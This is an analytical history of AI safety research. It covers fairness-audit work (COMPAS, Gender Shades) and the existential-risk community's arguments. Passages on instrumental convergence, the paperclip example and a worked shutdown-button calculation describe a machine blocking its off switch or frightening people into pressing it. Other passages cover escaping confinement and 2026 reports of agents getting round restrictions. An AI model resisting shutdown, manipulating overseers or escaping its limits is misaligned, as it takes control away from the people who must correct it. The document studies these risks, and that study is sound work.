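The field's mathematics is older still. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed much discrimination in American education and employment, critics asked whether entrance and hiring tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group. She compared students' SAT scores with their grades at three institutions and found little evidence of such bias. Robert Thorndike objected that people could still use a test unfairly even if it was unbiased by her definition. He wanted the ratio of people accepted to people who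 would succeed to be the same for each group.

In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed these two standards, and two more, as correlations. Suppose that success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. The scores of a fair test must then have a correlation with group membership of 0.4 by Cleary's standard (0.2 ÷ 0.5), 0.2 by Thorndike's, 0.1 by the third (0.2 × 0.5), and zero by the fourth, so no test can meet two of these standards at once. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or group membership has no correlation with success.

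Two years later Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group. Machine learning researchers published an equivalent definition in 2016. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that the earlier work stopped soon after a journal devoted an issue to the subject in 1976, because the definitions conflicted and statistics could not show which one to prefer. Several of the earlier researchers had concluded that the choice depended on people's values.

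### From a workshop to a conference

The present field took shape at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised at an AI conference in Montreal in December 2014. The field held its first separate conference, now called FAccT, in February 2018.

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) credit two outside groups with speeding up this growth: legal scholars, who argued that data-driven systems could break anti-discrimination law, and journalists, who investigated a program that courts were using. The conference attracted lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists, and its members became more willing over time to ask whether a technology such as police facial recognition should exist at all.

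### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and compared them with arrest records. It counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

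The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the percentages in the last row follow from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those who reoffended, rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those rated higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |

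The first and last rows count the same 805 black defendants and 349 white defendants but divide by different totals. ProPublica relied on the first two rows and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe relied on figures like those in the last row, by which a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either group. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the name of Northpointe's successor, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias.

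The two measures are easy to confuse. In its reply to the company, ProPublica wrote that 45 per cent of black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified, but the correct figure for that group is 37 per cent.

### Why the score could not satisfy both sides

A risk score is calibrated if a given score means the same risk in every group. For example, about 60 per cent of people given a 60 per cent risk reoffend, whether they are black or white. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score rates high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk.

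Suppose a score rates people in two groups of 100 as either high or low risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of people rated high reoffend, as do 20 per cent of people rated low, so the score is calibrated. The groups differ in their base rates, the share of all members who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Rated low | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
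| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Among people who will not reoffend, members of group A are about four times as likely to get a high rating as members of group B, even though a given rating corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

Other numbers would not remove the problem. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of people rated high who reoffend, and *m* the false negative rate. Out of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the score catches *Np*(1 − *m*) of them. These people make up a share *v* of everyone rated high, so the number wrongly rated high is *Np*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives:

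False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.9, or 60 per cent. If two groups have the same *v* and *m*, the last two factors are identical, but the first still depends on the base rate. Groups with different base rates must therefore have different false positive rates, unless every high rating is correct.

The equation comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which applied it to COMPAS. In the Florida data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a score that met Northpointe's standard had to fail ProPublica's. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. A calibrated score can give reoffenders the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders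 the same average score in both groups, only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal reoffending rates. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or those rates are nearly equal.

A developer could equalise the error rates by letting "high" mean a different level of risk in each group. But as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a judge who knew this would have reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that "you can't have it all."

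The result explains the dispute, but it does not show that COMPAS was fair. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's, and no theorem establishes whose view should count for more. The base rates also measure arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates that forces the trade-off comes from policing. The theorem also does not explain ProPublica's finding that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar records, ages and later arrests.

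ProPublica's data also had a flaw. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had wrongly included some reoffenders who were tracked for less than two years after they were scored. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates on which the story relied.

### Gender Shades

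For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Companies could report good overall accuracy partly because the usual test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, who made up 79.6 per cent of one standard collection and 86.2 per cent of another.

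Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. The table gives the percentage of faces each program got wrong.

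| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Breaking down the results by sex or skin type alone would not have revealed the worst failures. Face++ did very well on darker men and fairly well on lighter women, but it misclassified more than a third of darker women. Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether poorer photographs from African parliaments could explain the results. They looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistently good and showed people of many skin types. Everyone Microsoft's system misclassified in that group was a darker-skinned woman.

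The study did not test whether software could recognise a particular person, which is what police usually want it to do. It also could not establish that skin colour caused the errors, because unfamiliar facial shapes, clothing or hairstyles might have contributed.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and found that all three companies had improved. Microsoft's error rate for darker women had fallen below 2 per cent. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, misclassified nearly a third of darker women. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Clarifai, a company no one had publicly audited for this task, had notably larger gaps than Microsoft and Amazon. This suggests that public audits push companies to improve, though Clarifai may have been worse from the start.

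Other audits found that the problem went beyond a few products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that a large US government evaluation in 2019 found that false match rates in face recognition differed by orders of magnitude between demographic groups. *Two-Face* (2021) notes that disparities persisted after the first audit and counts IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition among the good effects of such studies. IBM announced the withdrawal in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were probably only part of the reason.

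### The case for this lineage as a founder

The strongest version of the founding claim is that fairness and accountability researchers documented harm from AI in use, developed ways to measure it and helped change the law, while others were discussing machines that did not exist. Nobody in the lineage seems to have made the full claim.

There is good evidence that other groups adopted fairness researchers' methods. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, traces many later studies of image software to *Gender Shades*. At the field's 2019 conference, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, short documents that report how well a model works for different groups of people. OpenAI's 2023 system card for its model GPT-4, which covers dangers such as help with making weapons, acknowledges model cards as an inspiration. The claims for Wiener and machine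 ethics lack such a documented link between one group's method and another's practice. Fairness researchers also built institutions early. They had a conference by 2019, while Andrus and colleagues observed in 2021 that AI safety still had no independent one.

The law has changed, but unevenly. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to use COMPAS but required written warnings about its limits, including doubts about its treatment of minorities. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to commission and publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and found only 18 published audits, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

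The contrast with "hypothetical systems" is overstated. Investigators had documented the Therac-25's fatal software errors more than twenty years before the COMPAS story, although that machine did not use AI. By 2018, some researchers who worried about extinction were also running experiments on real systems.

Two essays used the lineage's record to make an argument about AI safety. Gebru wrote one of them, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, for *Wired* in 2022, two years after she left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google forced her out, while Google said she resigned. In the essay, she criticised the influence of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good and that funds much of AI safety. She argued that it had shaped the research agenda in ways that fed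 a race to build harmful systems.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wanted to change the field from within. They observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit the dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system's risks as part of the systems of people and institutions around it. Leveson had said much the same about radiation machines, and Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) acknowledges that such approaches have a long history in safety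 engineering.

### Objections to the claim

Much of this work was not presented as safety research. Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote about bias, and the conference's name refers to fairness, accountability and transparency. Some critics treat AI safety as their opponents' field. Émile Torres, who moved from AI safety to AI ethics, said in an interview with Hendrix (*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024) that AI safety came directly out of the transhumanist and related movements that Torres and Gebru criticise.

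In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition software to compare members of the US Congress with police photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the group had used the default confidence setting of 80 per cent and that police should use a much higher one. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats this as a dispute about what "safety" means. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) went further and, as Wang notes, dealt with discrimination under its principle of safe and effective systems. If AI safety means preventing harm from AI, it includes fairness research, whatever the researchers called their work, but that doesn't mean the field got its name from them.

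Another objection is that the lineage's remedies are hard to build into training. Developers can train a classifier to equalise false positive rates, adjust its training data or change its outputs afterwards. But they must still choose which kind of fairness to give up, and a language model that answers any question has no single error rate to equalise. Other remedies, such as a right to appeal or a ban on some use, cannot be training targets. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that accountability should include consent and redress, which their audit did not address.

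Fairness researchers have made a version of this objection themselves. Andrew Selbst and colleagues, whose paper Data & Society recommends, list five traps for computer scientists who try to build fairness into a model, including the assumption that a technical solution is always possible or appropriate. They take the objection to show that the remedy often lies outside training. That answer is more useful to a court, which can stop using a risk score, than to a developer who has decided to release a general-purpose model and needs to know how to train it.

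The most serious objection is that AI could cause kinds of harm that it isn't causing now. ProPublica needed two years of arrest records and thousands of defendants to find a pattern of errors. Nobody can use that method to study an accident that would happen only once, or the machine Wiener feared, which acts too fast for people to interrupt. Real AI agents have recently escaped from test environments, but comparing error rates between groups would not have predicted those escapes.

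Heidy Khlaaf gives a partial reply in an article that Data & Society quotes. She argues that people who cannot prevent today's harms, such as discrimination, are poorly prepared to trace and control larger ones. Her argument is a good reason to build institutions that can investigate AI companies and hold them accountable for failures, but it does not show that those institutions would know what to look for in a new kind of danger.

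### The lineage in 2025 and 2026

The two groups had begun to talk before then. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting Stanford hosted in November 2023 between AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges past conflict over priorities but finds considerable overlap in what people want from AI. Its co-authors include Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with human extinction.

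The lineage has lost support in the US government. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on AI risk.

Critics now focus more on the word "safety" itself. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 public documents from three chatbot companies. They found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments while leaving unclear who must answer for harm. They warn other researchers against adopting the companies' definitions. Their own definition of safety includes equitable access, transparency and accountability, so the companies' documents were always likely to fall short of it.

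Auditors have moved on to programs that generate faces. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tests image generators from Google and OpenAI for bias in gender and skin tone. *Gender Shades* could count mistakes because each portrait showed a known person, but a request for a picture of a doctor has no correct answer. Auditors must therefore first decide what mix of faces would be fair. The test researchers of the 1970s were divided over the same kind of choice.

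## The existential-risk community

The existential-risk community formed around the danger that people would permanently lose control to machines far more intelligent than themselves, a harm that nobody could study afterwards. Its members have written their own history several times. Luke Muehlhauser compiled a timeline of early ideas in 2012, while running Yudkowsky's institute. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone divided the history into three eras: speculation until about 2000, then formal reasoning, and then a period of increasingly experimental work that began soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

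### The intelligence explosion

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. His timeline also includes I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. In 1959, the year of Wiener's Chicago lecture, Good argued that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one. He thought it important that such machines have the aim of serving human beings.

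Good's best-known version of the argument dates from 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

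People who quote the passage often drop that condition, as the film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also tend to omit the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He was writing during the Cold War and hoped machines would help people with problems they could not solve themselves. In 1998 he changed his mind, writing in a biographical note for an award that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

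Whether the explosion happens depends on how hard each improvement is, though Good called it unquestionable. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some measure of design ability. If each generation scores 50% higher than the last, the scores go 150, 225, 338 and keep rising without limit. If each gain is only half the size of the previous one, they go 150, 175, 187.5 and never reach 200. Good's definition does not settle which pattern would hold. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this at length in 2008, with Yudkowsky expecting a sudden leap and Hanson expecting more gradual change.

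Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that technology would produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a word John von Neumann had used for runaway technological progress. Vinge quoted Good at length but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

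Vinge also considered two safeguards. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by guards who think a million times more slowly. For each minute the guards had, the prisoner would have the equivalent of nearly two years to devise helpful advice that would also lead to escape. The other safeguard was to build in rules like Asimov's. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would choose machines without them. He also expected laws against the technology to fail, because they would only ensure that someone else got it first. He listed human extinction as one possible outcome and thought there might be worse ones.

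### An institute that set out to build the machine

Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979, has said that he read a passage by Vinge about the Singularity and knew at once how he would spend his life. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI now acknowledges that it first aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It says it turned to the alignment problem around 2003.

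The institute's tax forms complicate that date. The table summarises the missions stated on those forms, as recorded in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

| Years | Stated mission |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying general AI and foster a community to study it |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
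| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |

The founders thus had some concern for safety from the start, and the institute kept the option of building the machine itself until at least 2015. In 2008 it helped fund OpenCog, an open project to develop general AI. Tax forms often lag behind what an organisation does, so its priorities may well have changed around 2003 while the official wording stayed the same.

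Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls realizing that his 1997 plans, so far as they made sense at all, would have killed people. He had constructed careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. He now saw that being the best available project, or having a good argument for taking a risk, would not protect anyone if the machine turned out badly. He decided he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build it safely.

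Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in a comment on the essay. He thought that making a machine friendly would take longer than building a powerful one, so anyone who solved friendliness before starting to build would probably lose the race. He also expected people without a concrete design to miss important things. Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. People at AI companies still have much the same argument with their critics.

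Yudkowsky called the problem Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he set out a design for a benevolent machine and discussed how its psychology might differ from a person's. The machine's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would revise its idea of friendliness from experience. He later considered most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a different target, coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Burden notes that Yudkowsky did not settle how much agreement the machine would need. If, after such reflection, half of humanity would want to abolish ageing and half would not, the machine would have no clear instruction. The Andersons had a smaller version of this problem,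 because their medical program could learn only from cases on which ethicists agreed. Yudkowsky offered the idea as a philosophy of design and did not claim to know how to program it.

From 2005, Bostrom's institute at Oxford gave researchers a place to study these questions. His *Superintelligence* brought together the community's main arguments and reached a much wider audience, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it.

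### Goals, intelligence and paperclips

The central argument has two parts. The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. As a small-scale example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the program will search for ways to lose as skilfully as it used to search for ways to win. The thesis contradicts the assumption on which Yudkowsky's institute began, that a cleverer machine would also be morally better.

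The thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not show that a dangerous goal is likely. Developers train today's language models on vast amounts of human writing, which may make some goals much more likely than others.

The other part concerns means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would develop the same "drives", because certain things help with almost any goal. A machine cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. More money, materials, computing power and intelligence usually help too. A machine also has a reason to protect its goal. If its goal is to prove theorems, it will expect fewer theorems if people reprogram it to paint, and it judges that prospect by its current goal. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence.

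Wiener's comparison of machines with clever slaves did not explain why a machine would resist its masters. Omohundro argued that a machine has a reason to resist if it has a task and enough foresight to see that people might interrupt it, even if it has no love of life or resentment of them.

Bostrom's paperclip example combines the two parts. A superintelligent machine has one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It finds that it could make more by turning the Earth, including the people on it, into a paperclip factory. It foresees that people would try to stop it, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it prevents them from interfering.

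A machine told to make only a million paperclips and then shut down safely would still have a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting them, because it could never be certain that it had counted correctly. Suppose one count leaves a 1 in 100 chance of error. A second, independent count reduces this to 1 in 10,000, and a third to 1 in a million. Each count helps less than the one before, but the machine has no other goal, so any improvement is a reason to keep counting. A designer could fix this fault by telling it to stop once it is 99 per cent sure, but Bostrom's worry is that designers would have to foresee every such fault in tasks much harder to describe than making paperclips.

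### The shutdown button

A shutdown button does not avoid the problem for a machine that maximises expected utility, though it seems to let people stop the machine whatever its goal. Nate Soares and colleagues showed that such a machine will cause trouble whatever value its designers put on being shut down, a result Burden summarises.

Suppose finishing its ordinary task is worth 10 to the machine, and there is an even chance that people will press the button first. The machine can give up 1 to either block the button or do something alarming to make sure people press it. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

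| Value of being shut down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Get people to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (too low) | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 100 (too high) | 55 | 9 | 99 |
| 10 (equal to the task) | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If shutdown is worth nothing to the machine, it blocks the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth more than the task, the machine frightens people into pressing the button and never does its job. If the two are worth exactly the same, the machine leaves the button alone, as its designers wanted.

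That success lasts only until the machine finds a reckless plan. Suppose the plan has a 1 in 10 chance of a result worth 50 and otherwise achieves nothing. Without a button, it is worth 5, half as much as the ordinary task. With the button, the machine can block the button and keep 49 if the plan works, or get people to shut it down and collect 9 if the plan fails. The expected value is 0.1 × 49 + 0.9 × 9 = 13, so the machine prefers the gamble to its ordinary task. The shutdown payoff protects the machine when the plan fails, but people still have to live with whatever the plan did.

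Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The example shows that designers cannot make a machine corrigible just by choosing the right number. Corrigibility may still be possible, because designers might build a machine that does not weigh the button in this way.

### Objections to the arguments

Burden doubts the assumption behind much of this work, that a superintelligent machine would maximise expected utility. People are the most generally intelligent creatures known, yet they often act from anger or sadness, or make poor decisions. An advanced AI might not behave like an ideal maximiser either. Developers train many systems to maximise a reward, but a system trained this way will not necessarily pursue one goal consistently in every situation.

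Some early critics knew the institute well. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and its former director of research, complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument. He accepted that advanced AI might threaten human existence, but thought the institute was claiming far more than that. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the case for Friendly AI had always seemed to him to skip important steps. Both complaints were reasonable at the time, because the institute had scattered its reasoning across many blog posts and few papers. *Superintelligence* later partly answered them by putting the argument in one place.

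The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This misses Omohundro's point, since his machine seeks power only as a means to its existing goal. Grba is more persuasive when he objects that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously possible. Bostrom discusses several routes to it, but he could not describe a working design. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so it is now harder to doubt that machines can surpass people at demanding intellectual work. These proofs don't settle whether such machines will have stable goals of their own.

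*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) assesses the quality of the academic debate. The researchers searched two databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers on other subjects left 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the researchers. They found many bold claims with little support, and several papers that define dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness. They also found little discussion of who owns the computers, who would give an AI system power, and which institutions might stop it.

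The last criticism also applies to the paperclip story, which does not explain how a factory machine gets control of the world. The finding about consciousness is less relevant to the community's central argument, which does not involve consciousness. Bareis and colleagues studied only journals, so they left out Bostrom's book and the blogs and reports where the community has done much of its reasoning.

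### The claim to have founded a field

MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to advocate and carry out work on aligning superintelligence "as a technical problem", and as central to building the field. The strongest version of this founding claim is that the existential-risk community was the first to make preventing catastrophe from advanced AI a full-time subject of research.

The record before 2000 supports this. Wiener, Good and Vinge wrote their warnings while doing other jobs. Good called in 1970 for an association to discuss the dangers of superintelligent machines, but nobody founded one in the next two decades. Weld and Etzioni worked on the safety of software agents in 1994, but they were worried about agents deleting files. Yudkowsky began full-time work in 2000. His institute spent its first three years trying to speed AI up, but even if those years don't count, it started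 before Bostrom's institute and the first symposium on machine ethics. As late as March 2012, these two institutes were the only major ones working mainly on existential risk. They had kept the subject going for years before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought it to many mainstream AI researchers.

This is good evidence that the community built the first institutions for studying existential risk from AI. It also stated the problem in a form that others could dispute, as the shutdown example shows. The case that it created the field's methods is much weaker. In early 2012 the institute had more peer-reviewed papers forthcoming that year than it had published in the previous eleven years. It began a new programme of alignment research in 2017, and Soares wrote three years later that the effort had "largely failed". MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and wants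 governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

### The transhumanist genealogy

Critics describe the community's origins differently. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) trace its ideas to a group of movements they call the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Longtermists think people should give great weight to the welfare of future generations, who may vastly outnumber everyone alive today.

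Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, gives a detailed version of this history and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". The account begins with the Extropians, libertarians of the 1980s and 1990s who wanted to speed up radical technologies. By the late 1990s their politics embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics and governments to take them seriously. Bostrom and others set up more respectable organisations. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised transhumanists that they would win more support by promising to make new technologies safe and to share them fairly. In Gleiberman's account, transhumanists then replaced optimism with warnings while still promoting the same technologies.

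In an important 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", Bostrom estimated that settling the nearby galaxies one second earlier would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should accept a very long delay to make survival slightly more likely, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a disaster would destroy a future of at least a billion years, lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth at least 10 million years of that future.

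The existential-risk community does have ties to transhumanism. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all took part in the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Yudkowsky's institute sponsored its conferences in 2004 and 2005. Yudkowsky is open about this. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he and Soares say they both still dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures", and Yudkowsky adds that he spent several years trying to create AI as quickly as possible.

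The charge of a disguise is harder to support, because people who only pretended to worry about AI to promote it would hardly campaign for a worldwide halt. Gleiberman could answer that warnings also advertise a technology's power, and that MIRI would still consider it a tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. But if both enthusiasm and opposition count as evidence of promotion, it is hard to see what could count against the charge. The story also leaves out some of effective altruism's other ancestors, such as the philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments about famine and poverty influenced many of its members.

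Defenders of the community can reply that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. The shutdown example does not depend on any transhumanist premise, and even someone who dislikes the Extropians can check its arithmetic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, came to fear human extinction from AI after long careers outside these movements.

The reply works less well for claims about priorities. Bostrom's calculation depends on counting possible future people as heavily as living ones, and on assuming that humanity will spread through space. People who reject those premises may still think that advanced AI is dangerous, but they need not conclude that reducing the danger outweighs almost everything else. Ancestry also matters when outsiders have to rely on the community's judgment, such as its members' estimates of the chance of extinction,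 because a shared background can lead people to make the same mistakes.

### The incidents of 2026

Bareis and colleagues hold that nobody can prove or disprove forecasts of uncontrollable AI, and researchers can judge only how plausible they are. By mid-October 2026 there were at least some incidents to observe, as OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

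People who accept Omohundro's argument see such cases as early confirmation. He predicted that a machine with an ordinary task would treat human control as one more obstacle, and an agent that gets around a restriction to finish its work seems to fit that prediction. Others see ordinary engineering failures, in which a company gave an unreliable program too much access, vague instructions and too little supervision. Leveson described accidents of that sort long before anyone built an AI agent.

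Both descriptions can be true of the same incident, so counting incidents cannot decide between them. Knowing what makes the behaviour stop would be more informative. If clearer instructions and narrower permissions end it, the engineers' account is sufficient. If more capable agents keep finding ways round their limits on many unrelated tasks, and hide what they have done, Omohundro's account becomes more convincing. Even then, the evidence would concern agents that people can still shut down, while the community mainly fears machines that people cannot shut down.

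## How the field got its name and first shared agenda, 2010 to 2016

Roman Yampolskiy has the best-documented claim to have named AI safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) write that he coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, with "AI Safety" as its short form, and presented his ideas at a peer-reviewed conference the next year. Before that, they add, people usually called the subject "machine ethics" or "Friendly AI". (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is apparently a joke about word-processing software.)

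Yampolskiy allows that someone may have used the phrase informally before him, and claims only that, as far as he knows, he was the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication and the one who made it popular. A footnote mentions M. Rodd's 1995 article in an engineering journal, "Safe AI—is this possible?" The Singularity Institute also wrote of developing "safe" AI on its tax forms from 2007. So engineers and the existential-risk community had each linked AI and safety before 2010. This does not refute Yampolskiy's claim, because calling a machine safe is different from naming a field.

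It is harder to show that others took the name from him. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote their paper on safety engineering while Fox was at the Singularity Institute. By August 2014 the institute had become MIRI, and an essay on its website used "AI safety engineering" and cited Yampolskiy, though for his work on confining an AI and not for the phrase. The name could plausibly have reached the community this way, but "AI" and "safety" are ordinary words that others could easily have combined on their own.

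### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It admitted no journalists, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme and names the people in the group photograph. They include James Moor and Wendell Wallach from machine ethics, as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Vinge. The three founders of DeepMind and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, also attended. One session was about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and others covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI.

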